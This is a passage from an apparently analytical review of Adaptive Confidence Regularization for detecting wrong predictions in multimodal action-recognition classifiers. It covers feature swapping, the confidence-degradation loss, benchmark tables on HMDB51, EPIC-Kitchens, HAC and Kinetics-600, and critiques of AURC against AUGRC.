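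A closer imitation of a classifier's errors would combine the video features of a cyclist with the flow features of a pedestrian. Each modality's features would be intact, but the two modalities would support different answers. The 2026 comparisons do not include this kind of outlier.

It is also unclear why the swapped features should be next to each other. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring positions in a feature vector need not be related, because their order is largely an accident of training. Shuffling a network's features and rearranging the classifier's weights to match would leave every prediction unchanged, but would turn a contiguous block into a scattered set. If a network's features have no particular order, swapping a block is much like swapping the same number of random positions.

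Liu and colleagues give two replies in the supplement. They first argue that real failures are usually localised, such as a few seconds of missing audio or a blurred region of the video, so the disruption should be localised too. But the features summarise a whole clip, and a block of them doesn't correspond to a few seconds or a part of the picture. Missing audio could change features anywhere in the vector.

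They also point to experiments in which block swaps beat random changes to the features. In the full method, AUROC was 92.0% with MFS and 91.3% with Feature Mixing, a small difference for a test set of this size. Replacing random features with zeros gave 91.2% even though it creates no conflict between modalities, so conflict seems to account for little, if any, of the benefit.

Their second reply, about the meaning of the outliers, is that the classifier's predictions on original and swapped features agreed in 99.2% of cases, with confidence 0.1 lower after the swap. This is good evidence that the outliers stay close to the classes they came from, which was one of the lessons of OpenMix. It is weaker evidence that they resemble errors, because serious conflicts between modalities should change the predictions more often. Most of these outliers look more like slightly damaged versions of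 clips that the classifier gets right.

For 57% of the block lengths, λ is above one half, so the label gives the outlier class more weight than the true class, even though the network can still nearly always recognise the action. MFS may work mainly by teaching the classifier to be less confident about unusual combinations of features, whatever caused them.

### Confidence degradation

The other half of ACR is based on what Liu and colleagues call confidence degradation. The network has a classifier that uses the joined features and a separate classifier for each modality. Confidence degradation occurs when the combined prediction is less confident than at least one of the single-modality predictions.

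Suppose a person is pushing a bicycle. The video classifier predicts "cyclist" with a confidence of 0.90, and the flow classifier, which detects walking, predicts "pedestrian" with 0.70. The combined classifier predicts "pedestrian" with only 0.55, so its confidence has degraded relative to both.

Degradation was more common when the combined answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues report that, on four sets of action clips, its rate was higher among errors by 22.0% (Kinetics-600), 23.1% (EPIC-Kitchens), 32.4% (HMDB51) and 52.4% (HAC). They suggest that misclassified clips often contain conflicting or ambiguous signals, which make the combined prediction less certain.

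They go further and call degradation theoretically inconsistent, because adding a modality can't increase the conditional entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain the label remains once the inputs are known:

H(Y | both modalities) ≤ H(Y | one modality).

The inequality holds on average over all inputs, but on a single input, more evidence can rightly make a classifier less certain. Suppose two classes are equally common, video points to the right one 90% of the time and flow 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. An ideal classifier given these rates would behave as follows.

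| Video and flow | Share of inputs | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 74% | 0.97 |
| Disagree | 26% | 0.69 |

With video alone, confidence is always 0.90. Adding flow reduces the average uncertainty from 0.47 to 0.36 bits, as the theorem requires, but confidence still degrades on 26% of inputs. The ideal classifier follows the video whenever the two disagree, so it is wrong 10% of the time. Its confidence degrades on 80% of its errors but only 20% of its correct answers. We would therefore expect the pattern that Liu and colleagues found from a classifier that combines its evidence correctly.

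They also cite Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for a given conditional entropy. It also uses the true entropy averaged over inputs, which may differ from a trained network's confidence on a particular clip. In the two-class example, the version they use gives a minimum below zero, so it doesn't constrain the error rate.

### The Adaptive Confidence Loss

ACL penalises degradation during training. With two modalities, it is

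L_acl = ½ [max(0, conf₁ − conf) + max(0, conf₂ − conf)],

where conf is the combined confidence and conf₁ and conf₂ are those of the single modalities. For the person with the bicycle, it is ½ × (0.35 + 0.15), or 0.25. If the combined confidence were 0.95, there would be no penalty. The full training loss of ACR is

L = L_cls + L_outlier + 2 L_acl,

where L_cls is the ordinary classification loss and L_outlier is the loss on the MFS outliers.

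Ma, Zhang and colleagues had already proposed nearly the same penalty in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (2023). They found that when they removed a modality, confidence rose for between 3% and 44% of test examples, depending on the data and the model. Their method removes a modality at random during training and penalises the network if its confidence goes up. With two modalities, averaging this penalty over which one is removed gives exactly the form of ACL. The main difference is that Ma and colleagues remove or corrupt part of the input to one model, while ACL compares separate classifiers. Liu and colleagues describe ACL as novel and don't cite the earlier work.

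Ma and colleagues also tried penalising the confidence difference on every example, including those where the combined prediction was already more confident. This drove confidence in single modalities extremely low, so they limited the penalty to examples where removing a modality raises confidence.

### Does the penalty remove a warning sign?

If low combined confidence is a sign of error, ACL's penalty on it could remove the signal that the system uses to reject wrong answers. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the combined answer is right. Training can reduce it by raising the combined confidence or by lowering the confidence of the single modalities, and raising the combined confidence would be harmful when the combined answer is wrong.

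Liu and colleagues reply that the classification loss prevents this. When the combined answer is wrong, that loss lowers its confidence, so training has to reduce the penalty by making the overconfident modality less confident. In their example, the video is clear but corrupted audio leads to a confident wrong answer. After enough such cases, the audio network should become less confident.

The gradients support this only in part. Suppose the person with the bicycle counts as a cyclist, and the combined classifier gives "pedestrian" 0.55, "cyclist" 0.40 and "car" 0.05. The classification loss pushes the "pedestrian" logit down with a strength of 0.55. ACL, weighted by 2, pushes it up by 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.495, which cancels 90% of the correction. If the wrong class had a probability below one half and both modalities were still more confident, ACL would be stronger than the classification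 loss, and training would raise the wrong logit. In the example, the true class's logit still rises, so training can eventually correct the answer.

The argument also requires each modality's own classifier to have an ordinary classification loss. Otherwise, these single-modality classifiers could avoid the penalty by giving every input a low-confidence prediction. Liu and colleagues write a single classification term and don't specify whether it covers them.

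The measurements are more reassuring than the theory. Liu and colleagues compared the average combined confidence without and with ACL.

| Dataset | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| HAC | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.62 |
| Kinetics-600 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.64 → 0.57 |

Confidence fell on errors and rose slightly on correct answers in all four datasets, contrary to the objection. Average confidence on errors also fell for the single modalities. On HMDB51, it fell from 0.77 to 0.46 for video and from 0.48 to 0.41 for flow. On EPIC-Kitchens, both fell by only 0.04.

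Averages don't show how well confidence ranks individual answers. A large drop on errors that already had low confidence would lower the average without making the confident errors easier to find. The networks with and without ACL also make different mistakes, so the two averages cover different clips. But AUROC also rose, from 88.3% to 90.3%, when Liu and colleagues added ACL alone to ordinary training on HMDB51.

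Ma and colleagues, a different group, found similar results. Their penalty lowered AURC in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and excess AURC in seven, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. One of the clearer differences was on SUN RGB-D, a set of indoor scenes, where AURC fell from 181.0 to 174.9 and excess AURC from 97.9 to 95.0.

The ideal classifier from the earlier example helps explain how a penalty on degradation could leave the ranking intact. When video and flow disagree, its combined confidence is 0.69, and it would have to raise this to 0.90 to avoid the penalty. Cases where they agree would still rank higher, at 0.97, although the raised scores would overstate the chance of being right. The gap would be much narrower, however, so with clips of varying quality, some doubtful answers could rank above correct ones.

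The weight given to ACL also matters. Liu and colleagues tried four weights with MFS on HMDB51, and the MFS result without ACL serves as a fifth, with a weight of zero.

| Weight of ACL | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.55 | 46.22 |
| 0.2 | 90.19 | 46.15 |
| 0.5 | 90.28 | 46.22 |
| 1.0 | 90.93 | 42.11 |
| 2.0 | 92.02 | 41.96 |

The two smallest weights brought no improvement, and most of the gain in AUROC came between weights of 1 and 2. The best weight was also the largest tested, so the results don't show at what weight the penalty stops helping and starts to do harm.

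A system could also use degradation directly by lowering its score whenever the combined prediction is less confident than the prediction from a single modality. This would need only the single-modality classifiers that ACR already trains, with no new loss. Liu and colleagues did not include such a score in their comparisons.

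## Measured gains in detecting wrong predictions

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Adaptive Confidence Regularization (ACR) on four datasets of action clips. ACR beat plain MSP on every measure, with the largest gains on HMDB51 and HAC. On EPIC-Kitchens, an older method ranked errors as well as ACR did. The researchers measured the contributions of ACR's parts only on HMDB51, where the feature swap accounted for just under half of the improvement in AURC.

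### The experiment

All four datasets come from MultiOOD. HMDB51 contains clips from films and YouTube, and HAC covers seven actions. The EPIC-Kitchens clips show one participant performing eight kitchen actions, and Kinetics-600 supplies 100 action classes.

Video and optical flow each have their own feature extractor, a SlowFast video network. Both extractors start from weights learned on Kinetics-400, another large action dataset. Liu and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on validation clips.

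Liu and colleagues compared ACR with ten baselines. Five are confidence scores for the same ordinary network: MSP, the largest logit, energy, entropy, and DOCTOR, which combines the probabilities of all the classes. The other five change the training: mixup, RegMixup, OpenMix, A2D, and CRL, which trains the network to rank its own confidence better. Liu and colleagues don't describe what they used for video and flow in place of OpenMix's outside photographs.

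The "best other" column gives the best result among the remaining eight baselines, which come from different methods in different rows.

| Dataset and measure | MSP | OpenMix | Best other | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51, AURC | 29.56 | 24.15 | 25.01 (A2D) | 19.97 |
| HMDB51, AUROC (%) | 88.28 | 90.13 | 90.39 (CRL) | 92.02 |
| HMDB51, FPR95 (%) | 52.07 | 51.33 | 46.40 (CRL) | 41.96 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, AURC | 115.03 | 112.14 | 105.25 (RegMixup) | 103.25 |
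| EPIC-Kitchens, AUROC (%) | 76.52 | 78.46 | 79.26 (RegMixup) | 79.27 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, FPR95 (%) | 76.84 | 73.68 | 75.41 (mixup) | 71.58 |
| HAC, AURC | 42.90 | 35.42 | 34.06 (mixup) | 27.41 |
| HAC, AUROC (%) | 89.27 | 87.51 | 89.77 (A2D) | 91.48 |
| HAC, FPR95 (%) | 66.67 | 54.84 | 55.88 (mixup) | 39.39 |
| Kinetics-600, AURC | 46.29 | 46.73 | 46.37 (DOCTOR) | 41.85 |
| Kinetics-600, AUROC (%) | 87.33 | 87.69 | 87.97 (A2D) | 88.99 |
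| Kinetics-600, FPR95 (%) | 61.29 | 60.27 | 59.79 (A2D) | 55.89 |

ACR has the best figure in every row, though its AUROC on EPIC-Kitchens is only 0.01 points above RegMixup's. No baseline is consistently second. On Kinetics-600, the other five training methods all have a worse AURC than plain MSP.

Changing only the confidence score helped little. On HMDB51, DOCTOR's AUROC was 88.4%, almost the same as MSP's, and energy's was lower, at 85.0%. Energy is commonly used to detect unknown classes, so this is another case where a method that suits that task is worse at detecting wrong predictions.

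Liu and colleagues sometimes write AURC with a percent sign, which makes the changes look ten times larger than they are. The HAC figure of 42.90 is an average error rate of 4.29%.

### From percentages to clips

The other datasets' percentages can be converted to approximate counts, as with the 877 clips of HMDB51. The table compares MSP with ACR at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions.

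| Dataset | Test clips | Errors | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 877 | 121 → 112 | 63 → 47 | 8.1% → 6.1% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 738 | 190 → 183 | 146 → 131 | 21.9% → 19.9% |
| HAC | 218 | 39 → 33 | 26 → 13 | 13.3% → 6.9% |
| Kinetics-600 | 3,800 | 713 → 705 | 437 → 394 | 13.0% → 11.8% |

If a person reviewed every rejected clip on HMDB51, they would check about 95 clips from the ordinary network, including 58 errors, and about 103 from ACR, including 65 errors. With ACR, the reviewer would catch seven more errors by checking eight more clips, and the network also makes nine fewer errors before review.

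With ACR, about one in five accepted answers on EPIC-Kitchens is still wrong. A threshold this lenient would be of little use, and a stricter one would reject many more correct answers.

Two of the HAC figures are inconsistent with the reported accuracies. OpenMix's accuracy implies 37 errors, but no whole number out of 37 gives its FPR95 of 54.84%, which would fit 17 out of 31. The nearest possible values are 54.1% and 56.8%, so the discrepancy barely affects the comparison with ACR. CRL has a similar mismatch.

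### Could the gains be chance?

FPR95 is imprecise because the networks make so few errors on the test sets. If we treat each network's errors as independent random draws, these are the approximate 95% intervals for the drop in FPR95.

| Dataset | Drop in FPR95 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 10.1 | −3 to 23 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 5.3 | −4 to 14 |
| HAC | 27.3 | 5 to 50 |
| Kinetics-600 | 5.4 | 0.3 to 10.5 |

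Two of the intervals include zero, but FPR95 fell on all four datasets. Combining the four results gives a probability below 1 in 1,000 that the choice of test clips alone would produce such a result. This calculation is rough because it ignores the uncertainty in the threshold, which would widen the intervals, and the fact that both networks were tested on the same clips, which could narrow them.

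AUROC is usually steadier than FPR95 because it uses the whole ranking. On HMDB51 it rose by 3.7 points. The standard error of that difference, by a standard approximation, is between 1.6 and 2.7 points, depending on the assumed shape of the score distributions. The improvement is therefore probable but not certain on this dataset alone.

None of this accounts for the randomness of training. A network trained twice from different random starting points will make somewhat different errors, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars in the paper or its supplement.

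Two accuracies for ordinary training on HMDB51 suggest how large this variation might be. The ordinary network in the main experiment has an accuracy of 86.20%. For their test with unknown classes, Liu and colleagues instead list the ordinary network from Dong and colleagues, which has an accuracy of 87.23%, the same as ACR's. The two ordinary networks therefore differ by nine correct clips, the same gap as between ACR and its baseline. The networks' training may have differed in other ways too, but the HMDB51 results are weak evidence that ACR makes a classifier more accurate.

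Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, tested a ranking of methods more thoroughly. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from each test set by resampling its examples with replacement, averaged most results over five training runs, and then used a significance test that corrects for the number of comparisons. Resampling the ACR results would need no new training, only each clip's confidence score and whether the answer was right.

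The choice of settings could also make the HMDB51 result look better than it is. Liu and colleagues tested the full method with four weights for the Adaptive Confidence Loss (ACL), with the following results.

| Weight of ACL | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC on HMDB51 | 24.42 | 24.18 | 23.11 | 19.97 |

Liu and colleagues call the performance stable, but OpenMix's AURC was 24.15, so ACR's lead over it ranges from nothing to about 4 points. The last entry is the main test result, so these figures come from the test clips. If they used these figures to choose the weight, the HMDB51 comparison favours ACR, because its settings were chosen on the same clips used to evaluate it. The other three datasets are a fairer test if they reused the HMDB51 settings there.

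### Better ranking or fewer errors?

ACR's AURC is lower partly because its accuracy is higher. Subtracting the lowest possible AURC at each accuracy, using Geifman and colleagues' approximation, gives the following changes from MSP to ACR.

| Dataset | AURC | Lowest possible AURC | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 29.6 → 20.0 | 10.0 → 8.5 | 19.6 → 11.4 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 115.0 → 103.3 | 36.4 → 33.7 | 78.6 → 69.6 |
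| HAC | 42.9 → 27.4 | 17.1 → 12.1 | 25.8 → 15.3 |
| Kinetics-600 | 46.3 → 41.9 | 18.8 → 18.4 | 27.5 → 23.5 |

Most of the improvement over MSP remains after subtracting the floor. On HMDB51, the lower floor accounts for only about 1.5 of the 9.6 points. On HAC, where ACR made six fewer errors, it accounts for 5.0 of the 15.5 points.

On EPIC-Kitchens, ACR's AURC is 2.0 points better than RegMixup's, but both methods have an excess AURC of 69.6. ACR's AURC is lower because it makes five fewer errors. It ranks predictions no better than RegMixup does, as their nearly equal AUROCs also suggest.

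### A few confident errors can dominate AURC

Traub and colleagues object to AURC itself, because it gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. If a classifier makes an error on its k-th most confident prediction out of N, that error adds

(1/N) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N)

to the AURC. With the 877 clips of HMDB51, and multiplying by 1,000 as usual, the contributions are as follows.

| Position of the error | Added to AURC |
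|---|---|
| 1st | 8.4 |
| 10th | 5.2 |
| 100th | 2.5 |
| 439th (middle) | 0.8 |

A single error ranked first would therefore raise AURC by almost the whole difference between MSP and ACR. On HAC, which has only 218 clips, it would add 27 points, nearly ACR's entire AURC.

The extra weight on the most confident errors comes from thresholds that accept only a handful of predictions, which few real systems would use. If the system accepts one clip out of 877 and gets it wrong, its error rate is 100%, and AURC counts this as much as the error rate at any other threshold. One could still defend the weighting on the grounds that the most confident errors are the most dangerous, since they get past almost any threshold.

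A classifier can have a worse AURC than another even if it is more accurate and ranks its errors better. Traub and colleagues found such a case on CIFAR-10, with ranking measured by AUROC. The cause was a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Mistakes in the test labels may therefore worsen a classifier's AURC.

The ACR results contain a similar case. On HAC, A2D was more accurate than ordinary training with MSP (83.9% against 82.1%) and had a slightly higher AUROC (89.8% against 89.3%). But its AURC was worse, at 45.9 against 42.9. The test set is small enough that one or two confident errors could explain this.

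Excess AURC has the same weakness, because subtracting the floor leaves the weights of the confident errors unchanged. Traub and colleagues also cite evidence that excess AURC still depends on accuracy, so the above split between ranking and accuracy is only approximate.

They recommend the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) instead. It divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions, not just the accepted ones, and averages the result over all thresholds. An error in the most confident prediction counts about twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking, compared with more than ten times as much under AURC on HMDB51.

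AUGRC also follows directly from two figures that most papers already report:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²,

where acc is the accuracy. The first term is zero when the ranking is perfect, and the second is the lowest value possible at that accuracy. Improving either AUROC or accuracy while the other stays the same always lowers AUGRC.

Liu and colleagues don't report AUGRC, but the formula gives these values from their results, multiplied by 1,000.

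| Dataset | MSP | Best baseline | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 23.5 | 19.4 (OpenMix) | 17.0 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 78.0 | 71.8 (RegMixup) | 69.4 |
| HAC | 31.8 | 26.7 (A2D) | 22.4 |
| Kinetics-600 | 36.9 | 36.9 (MSP) | 33.8 |

ACR still comes first on all four datasets under AUGRC, so its lead doesn't depend on AURC's weighting, but the order of the baselines changes. On HAC, OpenMix is clearly better than MSP by AURC but slightly worse by AUGRC, while A2D moves from behind MSP to second place overall. In a study of 13 confidence scores, Traub and colleagues found that switching to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

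Researchers have not settled on one replacement for plain AURC. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, agree that accuracy distorts it. They use excess AURC as their main measure of ranking and report AUGRC as a check.

### How much the swap contributes

The gains described so far are for the full ACR method, which combines Multimodal Feature Swapping (MFS) with ACL. On HMDB51, Liu and colleagues also trained networks with only MFS or only ACL. The AUGRC values and error counts were again calculated arithmetically.

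| Training | AURC | AUGRC | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.56 | 23.5 | 88.28 | 86.20 | 63 of 121 |
| MFS only | 25.11 | 20.3 | 90.55 | 86.43 | 55 of 119 |
| ACL only | 24.48 | 19.9 | 90.32 | 86.77 | 51 of 116 |
| MFS and ACL | 19.97 | 17.0 | 92.02 | 87.23 | 47 of 112 |

Adding the feature swap (MFS) lowers AURC by 4.5 points, whether it is added to ordinary training or to ACL. MFS therefore accounts for about 47% of the total improvement, regardless of which part is added first. The AUROC gains from MFS and ACL overlap somewhat, since MFS adds 2.3 points on its own but only 1.7 on top of ACL. Adding MFS to ACL also reduces accepted errors by four clips.

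An outlier method with no extra loss would thus get roughly half of ACR's benefit, as measured by AURC. MFS alone had a slightly worse AURC than OpenMix (24.15) and A2D (25.01), but a higher AUROC than both. The lead over the best baseline on HMDB51 therefore depends on combining MFS with ACL.

There is no such breakdown for the other three datasets, so the swap's effect on HAC, Kinetics-600 and EPIC-Kitchens is unknown. On EPIC-Kitchens, ACR only matched RegMixup's ranking.

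### Swapping features or just damaging them

If MFS works because it creates conflicts between video and flow, it should beat cruder ways of damaging the features. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary training with training on outliers made by replacing random feature values with noise, replacing them with zeros, or using Feature Mixing. They concluded that every kind of outlier helps.

That comparison probably includes the effect of ACL as well as that of the outliers. The MFS result is identical to that of the full method, which includes ACL, and Liu and colleagues describe the alternatives as replacements for MFS. If they changed nothing else, each alternative also includes ACL, so the fair baseline is ACL alone.

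| Outliers used with ACL | AURC | AUGRC | AUROC (%) | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.48 | 19.9 | 90.32 | 51 of 116 |
| Random noise | 24.86 | 20.0 | 90.82 | 51 of 119 |
| Random zeros | 22.80 | 18.6 | 91.24 | 53 of 115 |
| Feature Mixing | 21.79 | 18.3 | 91.33 | 48 of 114 |
| MFS | 19.97 | 17.0 | 92.02 | 47 of 112 |

Measured this way, noise does not help overall. It raises AUROC by half a point, but AURC and AUGRC get slightly worse because the network makes three more errors.

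Setting features to zero lowers AURC by 1.7 points, Feature Mixing lowers it by 2.7 and MFS by 4.5, so exchanging real features seems to work better than erasing them.

The alternatives may also differ from MFS in more than how they corrupt the features. Liu and colleagues don't specify how many values they replaced with noise or zeros, or how they labelled the resulting outliers. If they kept Feature Mixing's usual uniform target, the difference in results between Feature Mixing and MFS could come from the labels rather than from swapping one continuous block.

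The difference is small. At the 95% threshold, the two networks accept 48 and 47 errors, and MFS classifies two more clips correctly overall. Its AURC is 1.8 points better, and moving a single error from the 10th most confident prediction to the 47th would produce about the same improvement.

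## Results under corrupted inputs, unknown classes and other conditions

Adaptive Confidence Regularization (ACR) did better than ordinary training in nearly all of Liu and colleagues' tests with corrupted video, unknown actions, and other modalities, networks and tasks. Each test used the whole method, so none separates the effect of feature swapping (MFS) from that of the Adaptive Confidence Loss (ACL).

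### Corrupted video

Liu and colleagues trained networks on clean HAC clips, then corrupted the video of the test clips in five ways, each at the highest severity level (5): defocus blur, frost, brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression. ACR improved AURC in most cases. They report no other measure here, so part of the improvement may come from fewer errors instead of better ranking.

The optical flow stayed clean throughout. With a real camera, frost or blur would damage the flow too, because software computes flow from the same frames. The test is closer to a situation where one of a car's sensors fails and another still works, which is the kind of conflict between modalities that ACR is meant to handle.

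Artificial corruptions may also be easier than natural changes. When Shin and Kim tested a ViT-B/16 image classifier, MSP detected errors with an AUROC of 85% to 86% on each group of artificial corruptions, 83% on artworks and other renditions of the same objects, and only 68% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that mislead classifiers. A more natural test of ACR would be to train a network on HAC's clips of people and test it on the cartoon characters.

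### Errors and unknown clips in one test

Liu and colleagues tested both tasks together by adding HAC clips to the HMDB51 test set as unknowns. The measures below show how well each method separated correct predictions from everything else.

| Training | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with MSP | 94.14 | 39.35 |
| CRL | 94.14 | 32.29 |
| A2D | 94.33 | 29.90 |
| Mixup | 95.35 | 24.92 |
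| ACR | 96.82 | 20.47 |

ACR did best, but the test almost entirely measures how well the system rejects unknown clips. The percentages are consistent with a test that includes all 3,381 HAC clips, while the network with ordinary training made only 121 errors on HMDB51 and the one with ACR made 112. Errors are therefore about 3% of what the system should reject. ACR's better ranking of errors accounts for only about 0.1 of the 2.7-point gain in AUROC.

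At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the ordinary network also accepts 63 errors and about 1,315 unknown clips. ACR accepts 47 errors and about 668 unknown clips, alongside about 727 correct answers, so nearly half of the answers it accepts are still wrong. That share would be much lower if unknown actions were rare.

### Unknown classes alone

To test the detection of unknown actions, Liu and colleagues kept HMDB51 as the known data and took unknown clips from Kinetics-600, UCF101, EPIC-Kitchens and HAC. They compared ACR with A2D plus NP-Mix, which Dong and colleagues designed for this task. The table gives the average FPR95 over the four unknown datasets, in percent.

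| Confidence score | Ordinary | A2D and NP-Mix | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 35.75 | 27.74 | 24.15 |
| Energy | 29.73 | 22.72 | 17.99 |
| Largest logit | 30.05 | 22.84 | 18.53 |
| GEN | 33.55 | 23.24 | 17.96 |

ACR has the lowest average FPR95 with every score. With the energy score, its average AUROC was 94.8%, compared with 92.6% for ordinary training and 93.9% for A2D plus NP-Mix. It also did slightly better than Feature Mixing, whose average FPR95 in the 2025 paper was 20.01%, even though ACR is a method for detecting errors. Without repeated runs, a difference of two points could be chance.

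FPR95 in this test probably has its reversed meaning, the share of known clips wrongly flagged as unknown. Whichever dataset supplies the unknowns, the figure corresponds to a whole number of clips out of 877, the size of the known test set. On that reading, false alarms with energy fall from about 261 to 158. Feature Mixing's HMDB51 results have the same baseline, so they probably use this meaning too. The comparisons between methods still hold.

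EPIC-Kitchens is again the exception. With the energy score, ACR raised FPR95 from 8.1% to 8.3% and lowered AUROC from 97.7% to 96.6%. With GEN, however, FPR95 fell from 8.2% to 2.6%, so the problem depends on the confidence score as well as the training.

Unlike outlier exposure, ACR improved detection of both unknown classes and errors on HMDB51, so training on outliers doesn't have to worsen one to improve the other. The reason may be the soft labels or ACL. Testing MFS alone on the unknown clips would help determine which.

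### Other modalities, networks and tasks

HAC also includes sound, and Liu and colleagues repeated the failure detection test on it with three input combinations that include sound. Each cell gives the result for MSP with ordinary training, then for ACR. The excess AURC again uses Geifman and colleagues' approximation.

| Modalities | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | AURC | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
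| Video, audio | 88.07 → 86.70 | 86.30 → 89.67 | 26.8 → 24.7 | 19.4 → 15.4 |
| Flow, audio | 68.35 → 71.10 | 82.46 → 83.96 | 118.0 → 98.5 | 61.6 → 52.0 |
| Video, flow, audio | 87.16 → 89.45 | 91.35 → 92.26 | 21.0 → 15.1 | 12.4 → 9.3 |

ACR raised accuracy with video and flow on all four datasets, but lowered it with video and audio. There, the classifier got 29 of the 218 clips wrong instead of 26, though at the 95% threshold it accepted 12 of its errors instead of 15. AURC improved by only two points because the better ranking only slightly outweighed the extra mistakes.

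On HAC, adding audio reduced the AURC more than adding ACR did. With only video and flow, ACR lowered it from 42.9 to 27.4. An ordinary network that also used audio reached 21.0, mainly because it made fewer mistakes, and its AUROC was about the same as ACR's without audio. Using ACR with all three modalities worked best.

To check that the gains don't depend on the SlowFast video network, Liu and colleagues extracted the HMDB51 features with I3D and TSN, two other video networks. Accuracy was 85.40% with both ordinary training and ACR. With ACR, AURC fell from 31.8 to 27.7 and AUROC rose from 88.2% to 90.0%. Both methods made 128 errors, so all of this improvement came from better ranking. At the 95% threshold, ACR accepted 66 of its errors, compared with 75 for ordinary training.

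The method also worked for labelling street scenes. On SemanticKITTI, with camera and LiDAR data, it raised AUROC for detecting wrongly labelled points from 80.0% to 84.5% and reduced AURC from 33.9 to 21.9. Part of the fall in AURC reflects fewer labelling errors, since mIoU also rose from 59.3% to 63.6%. MSP was the only baseline, so it is unclear whether OpenMix or A2D would have done as well.

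The Office-Home results show that a change in AURC can come mostly from a change in accuracy. The dataset contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles, and Liu and colleagues treated artworks and photographs as two modalities. AURC fell from 30.2 to 15.4, while AUROC rose only from 86.63% to 87.79%. Accuracy rose from 86.03% to 91.51%, which fits a drop from 51 errors to 31 in 365 test cases.

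AUGRC, the measure proposed by Traub and colleagues, can separate the effect of higher accuracy from that of higher AUROC. It was 25.8 with ordinary training and 13.1 with ACR. If accuracy had risen by the same amount and AUROC had not changed, AUGRC would have been 14.0. More than 90% of the improvement therefore comes from the classifier making fewer mistakes.

It is also unclear what the Office-Home result means in practice, because Liu and colleagues don't describe how they paired the pictures. A painting of a chair and a photograph of a chair seldom show the same chair. If they paired pictures by class, building the test inputs required the correct label, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

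### One score or two

The score that best detects unknown inputs may not be the best at detecting errors. According to Li and colleagues, Jaeger and colleagues (2023) showed that better OOD detection doesn't necessarily bring better failure detection, and called for tests that cover every source of failure. Shin and Kim cite the same study as finding that no logit-based score consistently beats MSP at detecting errors.

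Li and colleagues agree with testing everything together, but object that earlier joint tests used a single score. For their own system, which has separate OOD and confidence thresholds, they propose two double-scoring (DS) measures, DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

DS-F1 uses two quantities:

- precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, where any accepted unknown input counts as wrong;
- recall, the number of correct answers accepted, divided by the number of known inputs.

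Suppose a test has 100 known and 100 unknown inputs, and the classifier gets 80 of the known ones right. If a pair of thresholds accepts 70 right answers, 8 wrong answers on known inputs and 12 unknown inputs, precision is 70/90, or 0.78, and recall is 70/100, or 0.70. F1 combines them as 2 × 0.78 × 0.70 / (0.78 + 0.70), which is 0.74. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Recall can't exceed 0.80 here, so DS-F1 also rewards accuracy.

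DS-AURC extends AURC in the same way. Coverage is the share of known inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the share of errors and unknown inputs among everything it accepts. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC takes the lowest risk at each coverage level and averages these risks over all levels.

Two scores can never do worse than one by these measures if the thresholds are chosen using the test labels, because setting one threshold to accept everything leaves a single-score system. A real system doesn't have those labels, so Li and colleagues also chose thresholds on one mixture, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 images as unknowns, and applied them to another, with handwritten digits as unknowns. On a scale of 0 to 100, F1 was 24.4 with MSP alone, 24.9 with an OOD score alone and 26.0 with both. With thresholds chosen on the test data, the figures were 27.2, 30.3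 and 31.9. Using both scores still gave the highest F1 when the unknowns changed, but that F1 was 5.9 points lower, a larger difference than adding a second score made in either test.

They also used DS-AURC, where lower is better, to compare training methods on CIFAR-100. "Near" unknowns resemble the known images, unlike "far" ones such as digits and textures. The last column gives results with an added first check based on distance to training examples in feature space (KNN).

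| Training | Near, MSP only | Far, MSP only | Far, KNN and MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 202.4 | 367.6 | 334.7 |
| Mixup | 199.2 | 357.5 | 319.3 |
| RegMixup | 184.3 | 398.8 | 339.7 |
| CutMix | 257.7 | 427.0 | 312.5 |
| SURE | 199.1 | 393.3 | 339.7 |
| SURE+ | 173.5 | 314.0 | 252.9 |

RegMixup improved results on near unknown images but worsened them on far ones. SURE, which Li and colleagues describe as originally a failure prediction method, shows the same pattern. Adding the KNN check reduced RegMixup's disadvantage on far unknowns from 31 points to 5 and moved CutMix from last place to second. Evidently, the features of these networks still separate unknown images fairly well, even when MSP doesn't.

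SURE+ was best in all three columns without using outliers. It combines RegMixup, stronger distortions of the training images, training for flat minima, and weight averaging. Its accuracy was also four points higher than that of ordinary training, and higher accuracy alone lowers DS-AURC.

The benefit of blending images didn't carry over to a large pretrained network. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a DINOv3 vision transformer on ImageNet, with MSP as the only confidence score, both mixup and RegMixup gave a worse DS-AURC than ordinary fine-tuning for near and far unknowns. SURE+ still improved DS-AURC.

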